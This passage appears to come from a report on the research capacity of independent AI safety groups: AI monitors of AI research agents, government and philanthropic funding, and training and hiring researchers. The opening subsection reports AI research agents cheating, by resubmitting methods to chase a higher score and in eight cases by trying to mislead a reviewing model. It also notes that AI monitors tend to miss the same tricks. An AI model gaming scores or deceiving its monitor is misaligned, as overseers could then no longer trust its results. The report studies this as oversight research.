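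### Models that judge their relatives

Groups that can't check everything by hand may want to use AI to check AI work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the methods, approve the code and, afterward, confirm suspected cases of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewing model. The true number could be higher, because a reviewing model may overlook the same tricks as an AI researcher that runs on the same model.

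AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific paper reviews involving 45 scientists, reports that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of humans. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so agreement isn't necessarily a sign of error, but a second AI opinion still adds less than a second human one. If two monitors each miss 20 percent of cheating, only 4 percent gets past both when their misses are independent, but the full 20 percent does when they miss the same cases.

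The obvious remedy is to use another developer's model as the monitor, but this can be difficult. METR found that a monitor's accuracy depends on its strength relative to the agent's, and an unreleased model may be stronger than any monitor an outside group can use. A confidentiality agreement may also forbid sending one company's transcripts to another company's model. Groups can at least plant known flaws in some transcripts to see how many the monitor catches, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

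### Whether AI assistance narrows the gap

Companies have the same tools, so a general speed-up does not by itself help outsiders catch up. If everyone works twice as fast, a company that did 100 times as much research as a safety group still does 100 times as much.

Companies also get better tools, and get them earlier. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Chen's team, which included Anthropic researchers, ran an experiment that an outside group could not have attempted without Anthropic's help, because it needed an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that improved the early version's behavior, raising its score on a Petri audit to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent.

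The best argument that AI could narrow the gap is that safety groups are short of labor, while company teams have little spare computing power for extra labor to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that extra research labor may achieve little without more computing power for experiments. Suppose a company team has enough labor for 100 projects a year and enough chips for 110, while a safety group has enough labor for 4 and enough chips for 10. If AI makes labor 2.2 times as productive in both, the company team can complete only 10 percent more projects before it runs out of chips, while the safety group more than doubles its output, from 4 projects to almost 9.

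These numbers are invented, and the company would probably buy more chips. The argument also holds only if the group can afford the agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. A group of 50 would pay about $514,000 a year at that rate, or $30 million at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher. The group may therefore be able to afford much of the benefit, though heavier use presumably brings further gains.

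Groups such as METR's six researchers at Anthropic, who have access to company records but too few people to read them, would gain the most. University labs that are short of chips would gain less, and how much less depends on the size of their experiments. Chen's agents needed about 75 GPU hours of training for each failing, which a lab with four comparable GPUs could supply in less than a day. For larger models, agents can write the code faster, but the lab still has to wait for its chips.

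## Government and philanthropic funding

Safety groups rely mostly on philanthropic donors and governments to pay for chips, human baselines, security staff and AI agents. Some of these funders gave much more in 2026, while others paused or cut their programs. Delays are as big a problem as the amount of funding, because a group may wait most of a year for a grant and then need months to hire someone.

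### What each kind of money buys

A research grant pays for a project that researchers propose. Funders use grants for open questions, such as how to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect, because nobody can promise a particular answer. A contract pays for a service that the buyer specifies, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Core funding covers an organization's general costs, including salaries and security, and lets its managers choose the work. Governments fund their own institutes in much the same way, through an annual budget.

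The sponsor of a prize pays only for success. Competitors have to cover their own costs until they win, so a prize is of little use to a group that needs money for next month's salaries.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general support from donors, grants for single projects such as a public tracker of data centers, and contracts. Its clients in 2026 include the EU's AI Office, which pays it for technical consultations. METR also provides the office with technical assistance. These contracts probably matter less to either group's budget than to the AI Office, which gets specialists without hiring them. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on public research.

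### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute does its own research and funds research by others. Its planned budget for the 2025/26 financial year was £66 million. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations, though this amount would have bought less each year as prices and salaries rose.

A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included it. If the institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

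Groups outside government benefit from most of this only indirectly, through the institute's test results and free software such as Inspect. The institute's grants reach them directly but are smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the first grant program, which gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI could disrupt systems such as hospitals and financial markets. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and other security problems.

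The Alignment Project is much larger. It pools money from 16 governments, companies and philanthropies to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 projects won funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is a success rate of about 7 percent and an average of £450,000 per project.

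The recipients include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a team led by economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behavior. Many of the other projects are also in fields outside computer science, such as mathematics and cognitive science. Attracting established professors to AI safety adds capacity faster than training new researchers, though the professors may need time to learn which problems matter.

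The UK government announced the winners on February 20, 2026, and promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That round didn't happen, and by August the AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). Some of the new £120 million may pay for those grants. Meanwhile, the institute is growing, but its largest program for outsiders is closed.

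The pause also affects other countries. Canada's AI Safety Institute and a Canadian research organization, CIFAR, both support the Alignment Project, and Australia's institute joined in February. A small institute that contributes to a foreign fund does not have to select projects itself, but a decision in London can then block one of the ways Canada and Australia fund research.

Companies can apparently give far more than this when a government asks. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, more than seven times the value of the whole Alignment Project. Credits cost the companies less than their list price, and the lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than test the companies' models. Still, a small fraction of that amount would pay for many evaluations.

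### The United States

American public funding is less secure. No law guarantees the existence of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. counterpart to the British institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize funding. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations bill, and it could provide less than the authorized amount or nothing.

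The fiscal year began on October 1, but on November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the bill that funds the Department of Commerce, the center's parent department. The same bill funds the National Science Foundation, which many university computer scientists depend on. An agency that doesn't know its budget for the current year will find it hard to commit to three-year grants.

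The White House's science adviser told Congress in July that total federal funding for scientific research is set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Trump administration had already terminated or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not fit its priorities.

Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reports that Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, was trying to renew a federal grant when officials abruptly told him in January that the program was ending. He then won funding from the Genesis Mission, a new $5 billion initiative, because his lab was already developing AI to design genomes. The initiative has funded nearly 300 research efforts.

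Isaacs could move because the Genesis Mission pays scientists to use AI. Someone who studies how AI systems fail would have more trouble arguing that their work fits, so the new money doesn't replace lost grants for safety research. Even when funding returns after a reversal like this one, a lab that has let its engineers go has to find and train new ones.

### Philanthropy

Donors have increased their support for METR faster than any of these governments has increased its grants. On August 14, 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about twice what the Alignment Project gave its 60 teams combined. METR plans to use the money for work including measuring what models can do on their own, assessing company risks, testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

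CNBC compares the $71 million with the $13.6 million that METR received in contributions in 2024. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's previous large award came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the non-profit TED, raised about $38 million for a joint program by METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. That is more than METR's total contributions for the year, so at least $3.4 million of the award must have counted toward other years.

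Epoch AI's fundraising has grown in a similar way, but nearly all of its money comes from one donor. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it three grants in 2026:

- $2.74 million in March for the data center tracker;
- $600,000 in July for compute;
- $22.7 million in October for general support.

The October grant alone is larger than everything Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI from 2022 through 2025. The compute grant is modest by comparison, and would cover one researcher's use of AI agents for a year at the median OpenAI researcher's rate.

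Epoch AI publishes the amounts of nearly all donations it receives of $70,000 or more. These total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided 96 percent. Counting smaller gifts, one undisclosed grant and contract income would lower that share somewhat. But if Coefficient Giving had given half as much, no other listed donor could easily have made up the difference, since the next largest has given less than $700,000.

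A dominant donor has advantages. Coefficient Giving already knows Epoch AI well, which presumably makes it easier to add a compute budget between larger grants. But a change in the donor's strategy could close an organization that is doing good work. If the same foundation supports many safety groups, they could all run into financial trouble at once, leaving none able to take over the others' projects.

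Dependence on one donor can also influence what a group studies, even if the donor never interferes. Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partnership. Such independence protects what a group publishes about a question, but a group that wants its grant renewed may still avoid questions its donor finds unimportant.

Epoch AI has tried to protect itself in another way, by investing part of its funds in chip and AI stocks. If AI advances quickly and these stocks rise, Epoch will have more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives an organization that publishes influential AI forecasts a financial stake in the industry. An evaluator that reviews individual companies would find such investments harder to justify.

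### From call to result

The first round of the Alignment Project shows how long public money can take to reach a research team. The table combines the timetable from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* with the date the government announced the winners. The last two dates are estimates that assume the institute sent out funding agreements on the day of the announcement and everyone then used all the time allowed.

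| Step | Date | Time since the call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | July 30, 2025 | |
| Deadline for short applications | September 10, 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Shortlist | September 17, 2025 (planned) | 7 weeks |
| Full applications due | October 15, 2025 (planned) | 11 weeks |
| Decisions | November 5–19, 2025 (planned) | 14 to 16 weeks |
| Awards announced | February 20, 2026 | 29 weeks |
| Work begins | About March 20, 2026 (estimate) | 33 weeks |
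| First monthly payment | Late April 2026 (estimate) | 38 weeks |

The winners may have heard privately before February, and some could then have started earlier. Otherwise, the first payment came almost nine months after the call.

If a small group can't afford to advertise a job until that payment arrives, and then needs six months to fill it, the new researcher starts 15 months after the call. At the recent rate, the leading model would change about nine times in that period. If the project takes another year, the leading model will have changed about 16 times since the group wrote its research question.

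How much a 27-month wait matters depends on the project. An economic theory of how to control AI systems may be just as useful afterward, but a test of whether one company's newest model can evade monitoring would be useless by then, so ordinary grants are a poor way to pay for such tests.

The payment rules add to the problem. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports its progress, and considers advance payment only in exceptional cases. An average £450,000 project lasting a year would spend £37,500 in its first month before receiving anything. A university can easily lend a professor that much, but a new non-profit may have no reserves. Applicants must also pass background checks, and each of the 16 funders may score proposals by its own criteria.

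Some of this delay is useful. Public officials have to account for the money, and reviewers need time to tell good proposals from fashionable ones. The two-stage process also saved applicants a lot of work. The first stage asked for little more than 1,200 words, and only 101 teams had to write a full application, with four weeks of help from an expert. If a short application takes two days and a full one takes ten, applicants spent about ten working years in total on the competition, compared with 32 if all 800 had written full applications.

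### Ways to shorten the wait

Funders can get money to safety groups sooner by making small grants quickly or giving core funding for several years. They can also sign standing contracts that settle prices and confidentiality in advance, then order each test without a new negotiation.

The Challenge Fund is an example of the rapid approach. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it aims to decide on applications within about ten weeks and to start projects within two weeks of signing an agreement. The table estimates how long a group would wait to start work under each arrangement, again assuming that hiring someone takes six months. The numbers in parentheses show how many times the leading model would change in that time.

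| Funding | If the group has to hire | If it has the staff already |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant, on the Alignment Project's timetable | 15 months (9) | 8 months (5) |
| Rapid grant, on the Challenge Fund's planned timetable | 10 months (6) | 3 months (2) |
| Core funding or a standing contract already in place | 6 months (4) | Days or weeks (usually 0) |

The figures for rapid grants could be too optimistic. The Alignment Project also planned to decide within a few weeks of receiving full applications, but announced its awards three months later than that. Challenge Fund grants are at most £200,000, which might pay for one or two researchers for a year. That is useful for a single experiment or testing a new idea, but a group can't build a permanent team with it.

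Core funding saves the most time, provided that the group has already used it to hire people. No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of these funding arrangements for safety groups, but the Hugging Face investigation is one good example. METR, which took no payment, had agreed on its questions within eight days of OpenAI's admission. A group that had to apply for a grant first would still have been waiting for a decision when METR published its report. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also depends on core funding. CNBC reports that METR and other non-profits plan to use their own money to try out elements of embedded evaluation.

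Long-term core funding gives funders less control than project grants, which they can stop paying when a team misses its milestones. Under a five-year core grant, weak work may continue for years before anyone has to decide whether to renew it. Terms of two or three years, with a renewal decision a year before the money runs out, would limit this risk without forcing managers to raise money every year.

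Standing contracts suit governments, which often need answers on a schedule they don't control. The usual notice before a release is too short to negotiate terms and then run a test. But a contract that pays only for completed tests leaves the group with no income between orders. To keep a team ready, the agency has to pay it a fixed amount even in months with nothing to test, which may be hard to explain to auditors.

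None of these arrangements shortens the six months of hiring, so the best time to fund a group is before its work is needed. Agencies rarely have the freedom to do this. DSIT treats its published budgets as a guide and wants the option to move money away from programs that don't deliver. This makes sense for a department with £58.5 billion to spend over four years, but it makes long-term commitments to small groups less likely.

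### Whether groups can spend the money well

A group whose income suddenly rises may hire too quickly or start projects because they are easy to fund. METR seems to be at some risk of this, since its chief executive already finds researchers harder to find than money. But its new funding may be smaller per employee than its contributions in 2024, which came to about $680,000 for each of the 20 employees it had that spring. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year from it, or less than $500,000 for each of 49 employees. If its staff also keeps growing by 40 percent a year, the annual average over that period falls to about $330,000 per employee.

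These figures leave out anything METR raises later, and donors may pay sooner than I have assumed. At that level of funding, though, METR would have little trouble finding uses for the money. A group that can't find researchers to hire can still buy more human baselines, better security and more use of AI agents, though each of these needs someone to supervise it.

Vals AI shows how quickly an evaluator can expand. CNBC reports that the startup grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. A non-profit that studies loss of control might not be able to copy this growth, because Vals can offer its staff shares. It is also not yet clear from the company's growth whether its work has remained as good.

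### Existing groups or new ones

Existing groups can use new money soonest, which is the strongest reason to give it to them. They already have access to models, agreements with developers and systems for protecting secrets. The costs of these are largely fixed, so a larger group can spend more of each additional dollar on research. For example, two security specialists would be a sixth of the staff in a group of 12 but only a fiftieth in a group of 100.

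Grant rules also favor groups with a track record. The Alignment Project asked applicants for their five most relevant research outputs and required non-profits to have legal status in their own country. A team without an organization would have had to find a university or charity to apply on its behalf. Such rules protect public money, but they make it harder for funders to identify unknown teams that are better than well-known ones.

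Putting most of the money into a few groups has its own risks. When METR cut off its staff's access to sensitive data after the attack in May 2026, work that depended on that data presumably had to stop. If METR did most of the field's testing, one such incident could halt most of it. Groups that share methods and advisers may also make the same mistakes. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, gave a similar reason for supporting the Alignment Project, saying that alignment needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

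New groups are the better choice for questions that existing ones neglect, while urgent tests of unreleased models should mostly go to groups that already have access. A new team can also start inside an existing organization, as METR did at another non-profit. The 60 Alignment Project grants went largely to people whose institutions could handle payroll and cover costs until the money came. Funders could pay established groups to host new teams, with a budget that the team keeps if it leaves.

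## Training, hiring and keeping researchers

Most people who want to work on AI safety need a year or more of training before they can do research without close supervision. Several non-profits run training programs, universities offer doctorates, and AI companies train people too. The field has plenty of applicants but too few people with enough experience to supervise them, and AI companies want to hire those experienced people as well.

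### From newcomer to researcher

Many newcomers start with a course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs introductory online courses in which participants read about AI risks and discuss them in small groups. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches programmers the machine learning skills that safety experiments require. Courses are fairly easy to expand because one instructor can teach many people and reuse the exercises.

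Learning to do research takes closer supervision. In SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), participants work part-time and remotely on a project with a mentor. MATS, which the first section introduced, is more intensive. In the summer of 2026 it ran for 12 weeks, in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor. According to MATS, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget, housing, meals, travel and a dedicated research manager. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding.

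About 2,200 people applied for that summer's program and about 120 (5.5 percent) received offers. Applications closed in January, so a fellow who stays for an extension will finish 13 to 19 months after applying, which is still much less time than a doctorate takes.

Few people seem to work their way up through a series of training programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzes the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS. Only about 15 percent of the MATS fellows had done another fellowship first, though some profiles may leave out short courses. Across all nine programs, 11 percent did another fellowship afterward. The compiler thought doing a second fellowship was inefficient, but some people may need six months of training instead of three.

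After their last fellowship, people take jobs, start doctorates or found new groups. MATS says about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and it counts Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit, as one of them. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is an alumnus and believes the organization almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. A founder like him can add more capacity than dozens of other alumni, because a new group creates jobs for people who would otherwise have nowhere to work.

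### What happens to alumni

MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The best-documented figure behind such claims comes from its 2024 survey of people who had completed its first four programs. Richards reported on the forum LessWrong that 78 percent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, including 29 percent who were doing research without an employer.

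Only 46 percent of alumni replied to the survey, so the true share still in the field could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed. It is probably closer to the top of that range, but people with good careers to report are more likely to reply.

In the MATS alumni survey, only one respondent (1.4 percent) worked on making AI more capable. The full report lists three alumni in that category, but two answered too late to be counted in the percentages. Of the three, two worked at least partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic. Based on the data on nine fellowships, a rough estimate is that 4.5 percent of fellows worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. That estimate relied partly on AI tools and partly on a subjective judgment of who works in safety.

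It is much harder to find out how many alumni join companies' safety teams and how many go to non-profits, universities or government. A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. In its analysis of the survey, MATS associated 83 to 100 percent of each recent cohort with an AI safety organization and 50 to 100 percent with a frontier company. The two categories overlap and the analysis doesn't define them, so these figures can't show how many people each kind of employer gained.

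When the same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, the most common answer was better research or technical skills, chosen by 32 people. A stronger résumé was chosen by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a reference mostly helps an employer choose between candidates, so it adds a researcher only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty. That may well happen, since some safety groups would rather leave a position open than hire someone they are unsure about.

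None of these surveys has a comparison group. MATS turns down about 18 applicants for each one it accepts, and many of those it accepts would have found work in AI safety anyway. Suppose 75 percent of fellows stay in the field, but 50 percent of equally good applicants would have entered it without the program. In a cohort of 120, 90 fellows would then work in the field, but the program would have added only 30 of them.

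MATS could estimate this difference fairly cheaply. Its mentors rank applicants and put some on a waiting list, so it could follow the people who just missed an offer and compare them with those who just got one. The two groups would differ somewhat, but far less than fellows differ from the general public. Funders of a fellowship could make this follow-up a condition of the grant.

### Why more applicants don't produce more researchers

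An imaginary program shows what limits the supply of new researchers. It has 60 mentors, each of whom takes two fellows. Of these fellows, 75 percent stay in the field, and 40 percent of those who stay join non-profits, universities or government instead of companies:

*60 mentors × 2 fellows × 0.75 × 0.40 = 36 new researchers outside the companies*

In this calculation, the number of researchers produced does not depend on the number of applicants. If applications double from 2,200 to 4,400, the acceptance rate falls from 5.5 to 2.7 percent and the program still produces 36 researchers. They may be slightly better, because mentors have more people to choose from, but someone has to read twice as many applications. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. For its summer 2026 program, MATS used a language model to screen applicants and score their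 materials, and about 600 people reached mentor review.

Adding 10 mentors would raise the total from 36 to 42. Persuading half of the remaining fellows to join non-company groups, instead of 40 percent, would raise the total to 45 without any new mentors, provided those groups had jobs for them. For comparison, the number of technical staff across the whole field, including company safety teams, was growing by about 125 a year in 2025.

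Each mentor in the imaginary program would also have to take on more fellows than a MATS mentor does. MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows that summer, or about 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, 60 mentors would train 72 fellows, and only about 22 of them would end up working outside the companies.

Money is a smaller obstacle than mentoring, which the program can't buy as easily. The stipend and compute budget for 120 fellows comes to $3.24 million, or $90,000 for each of the 36 researchers. Housing, staff and extensions add to this, but the total is probably still small compared with what these researchers will earn in their first few years. A mentor who spends a day a week with fellows for 12 weeks gives up about 5 percent of a working year, and one who continues through a 12-month extension gives up a fifth. The best mentors also tend to be the people whose own research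 is hardest to interrupt.

Alumni become mentors slowly. If a third of the 36 can supervise others after four years, the program will then be adding 12 mentors a year, a fifth of the number it started with. Alumni who take company jobs may still train people for the non-profits, since MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

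### The shortage of experienced people

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, and many said that safety groups, too, lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organizations hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more. This protects their current projects, but it means fewer people get the experience they need to become senior.

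Employers in this position can't risk a bad hire, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate before or on recommendations from researchers they trust. They give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. This is probably unfair to capable people who don't know anyone in the field, including many outside Berkeley and London.

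The report summarizes impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who agreed on each point. MATS also has an interest in finding that fellowships matter, since it runs one. But the report includes some findings that don't favor fellowships. Some employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, and some larger organizations had enough supervisors but could not grow because of internal headcount limits.

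The interviews suggest that AI agents will not fill the gap, at least for now. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They also expected to place more value on research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and decide when to drop them.

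In tests in November 2026, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work, so agents can't yet replace the people it has most trouble finding. Agents may also worsen the shortage later. If groups stop hiring junior researchers because agents can run the experiments, they will have fewer senior ones in five years, and agents may not have good enough judgment by then to fill the gap.

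People MATS interviewed suggested two inexpensive improvements. Mentors could fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, which would make references easier to compare. This would take a mentor perhaps an hour or two and might save several employers from testing the same person. Groups could also run four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship does. Trials help a group find people who are already good enough, but they produce little research, don't train anyone and take up supervisors' time.

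### METR's trouble with hiring

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, discussed the shortage of AI safety researchers in an interview with Business Insider in the summer of 2026. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that she would ideally like METR to be many times its size and could raise the money, but could not find the people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage was already limiting which questions the group could study, especially about how AI models reason internally.

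The interview became known for a salary figure of up to $503,000. METR's August 2026 job posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, confirms it, with a range of $286,000 to $503,000. METR offered more for another role that month, up to $579,000 in its posting *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post by Ottenheimer (2026), quotes a similar maximum for a specialist in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins.

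METR's advertised pay has risen quickly. In 2024 it advertised for research scientists at $158,000 to $365,000. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff Research* listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional people. The table compares these ranges with one for a safety researcher at OpenAI, which comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

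| Job | Advertised | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher | May 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| METR, running evaluations | August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, application security | August 2026 | $328,000–$579,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | September 2026 | $402,000–$579,000 |

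METR's salaries are already close to a company's, so raising them further would probably not solve the problem by itself. METR also limits its choice of candidates by wanting technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out good people who won't move to one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Candidates may have to pass a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a paid trial that typically lasts two days, according to METR's *Careers*. This much screening is sensible when a bad hire would take up scarce supervision, but it also takes up experienced staff's time.

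METR says it can likely sponsor foreign recruits for an H-1B work visa that is exempt from the annual cap. This gives it an advantage over most companies, which have to enter a lottery for H-1B visas. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, so the exemption could help METR hire people whom a company wants but can't bring into the country.

The shortage may also have been easing when Barnes described it. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR mentioned strong interest from candidates. It had hired researchers from top doctoral programs, turned some of its best contractors into employees and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. In September, two researchers announced that they had left companies' safety teams for METR. But even if METR has grown from 35 people to 49 since the interview, that is still far short of growing many times over.

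METR's growth doesn't necessarily add people to the field. One critic who went through its staff list recognized about half of the people on it as having worked, or looked for work, in AI safety for four to eight years. Many of them would probably have joined a related project if METR hadn't hired them. Someone involved in METR's hiring disagreed that this effect was large, and said that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work. But most safety groups can't match a salary of $450,000, so METR's pay could easily make it harder for them to hire.

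### Pay, shares and reasons to leave

Salary is only part of what AI companies offer. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledges that METR pays about as much as the companies but cannot offer shares, which can be worth a great deal when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's recent successful stock market flotation will make it easier for its employees to sell their shares once they are allowed to.

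A non-profit can't realistically make up the difference in cash. Suppose a company gives each researcher $500,000 in shares a year on top of a salary like METR's. Matching that in cash for 49 people would cost $24.5 million a year, slightly more than METR would receive each year if donors paid its new commitments over three years.

Shares can also help the non-profits in the long run, because an employee who has sold enough of them may be able to afford a lower salary at METR, a university or a government. But anyone who keeps shares in a former employer has a conflict of interest, and might have to sell them or avoid reviewing that company.

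Universities and governments are further behind on pay. Doctoral students earn a small fraction of a company salary, and even the MATS stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year before housing and meals, less than a quarter of the lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement. The standard US federal pay scale ends at just under $200,000, although agencies can make some exceptions. An experienced evaluator who moved from METR to a government institute would usually take a large pay cut.

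Some researchers do leave AI companies for non-profits. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He had enjoyed his job, but thought there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current remedies are enough.

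Joe Benton made a similar move from Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wanted to work from the outside because a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. METR's independence was therefore part of its appeal to him. A group that gave companies more control over its findings might also lose recruits like Benton.

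Two resignations are too few to show a trend, and they became news partly because researchers rarely explain such moves in public. Nobody seems to count how many people move the other way. But many employees may be sympathetic. More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI development might be outpacing human control. If 2 percent of them moved to safety groups, those groups would gain 26 people, equal to more than half of METR's staff.

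Painter expects more of them to come if governments or the industry establish clear rules for outside review. This is plausible, because it is risky to leave a well-paid job for a field whose work depends on voluntary agreements. METR concedes in a job posting that its evaluations aren't yet fast and reliable enough to have a formal role in regulation. But clearer rules would increase demand for evaluators immediately, while people who decide to change jobs may take months to arrive.

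Keeping staff is at least as important as hiring them. A group of 49 that loses 15 percent of its staff a year has to hire seven people to stay the same size. To grow by 40 percent as well, it has to hire about 27. Halving its departures would mean three or four fewer hires, and senior staff would spend less time interviewing and training replacements. In the imaginary fellowship, losing one mentor also means 0.6 fewer non-company researchers in every cohort.

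### What universities can and can't do

Universities have many people whose job includes supervision, and non-profits badly need such people. Professors have students for years, and universities count training them as part of a professor's output, whereas senior researchers at safety groups usually have to mentor on top of other work. Universities also have plenty of students. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

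Academic jobs also offer more freedom to publish than company jobs. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most of the comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, not whether it was correct. He said this made people less willing to spend months on projects that the company might not let them publish. Tenured professors have little reason to worry about this unless they use a company's confidential data.

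The main problem for academic groups is that a doctorate can take six years, far longer than any model stays at the frontier. The training is still useful, because methods and judgment last longer than results about a single model. But a student who writes a thesis on the weaknesses of one model may find that the results are no longer interesting by the time of the defense.

Publishing also takes time. Machine learning researchers mostly avoid journal delays by posting their papers online before peer review, but they still have to write them. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". They may be right about an urgent finding, which they can release in a short note, but skipping papers altogether makes it harder for anyone outside a small circle to check the work.

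Some academics leave because they think they need a company job to study the best models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel this way, and some find their work less relevant without access. They are partly mistaken, because access varies within companies and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Universities could keep more of these researchers by negotiating access for whole departments, although a department may be harder to trust with secrets than a group like METR.

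Doctoral students can sometimes benefit the field without finishing their degrees. METR has hired people out of top doctoral programs, and a student who leaves after three years may contribute more at an evaluation organization than in a university department. But if too many leave, fewer people will become professors and train the next group of students. For some, a leave of absence would be better, because they could spend a year at METR or the UK AI Security Institute and still return to finish the degree.

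A joint appointment could let a professor work one day a week at an evaluator without giving up a tenured job. The professor could bring in students and learn which questions matter to people who test frontier models, and the evaluator would gain a supervisor. But one day a week isn't enough to run a live evaluation, and teaching and administration usually take up part of the other four. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because a student who helped to test an unreleased model might be unable to use the results in a thesis. Joint appointments are therefore best suited to research on evaluation methods that uses open-weight or public models.

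### Recruiting people with experience

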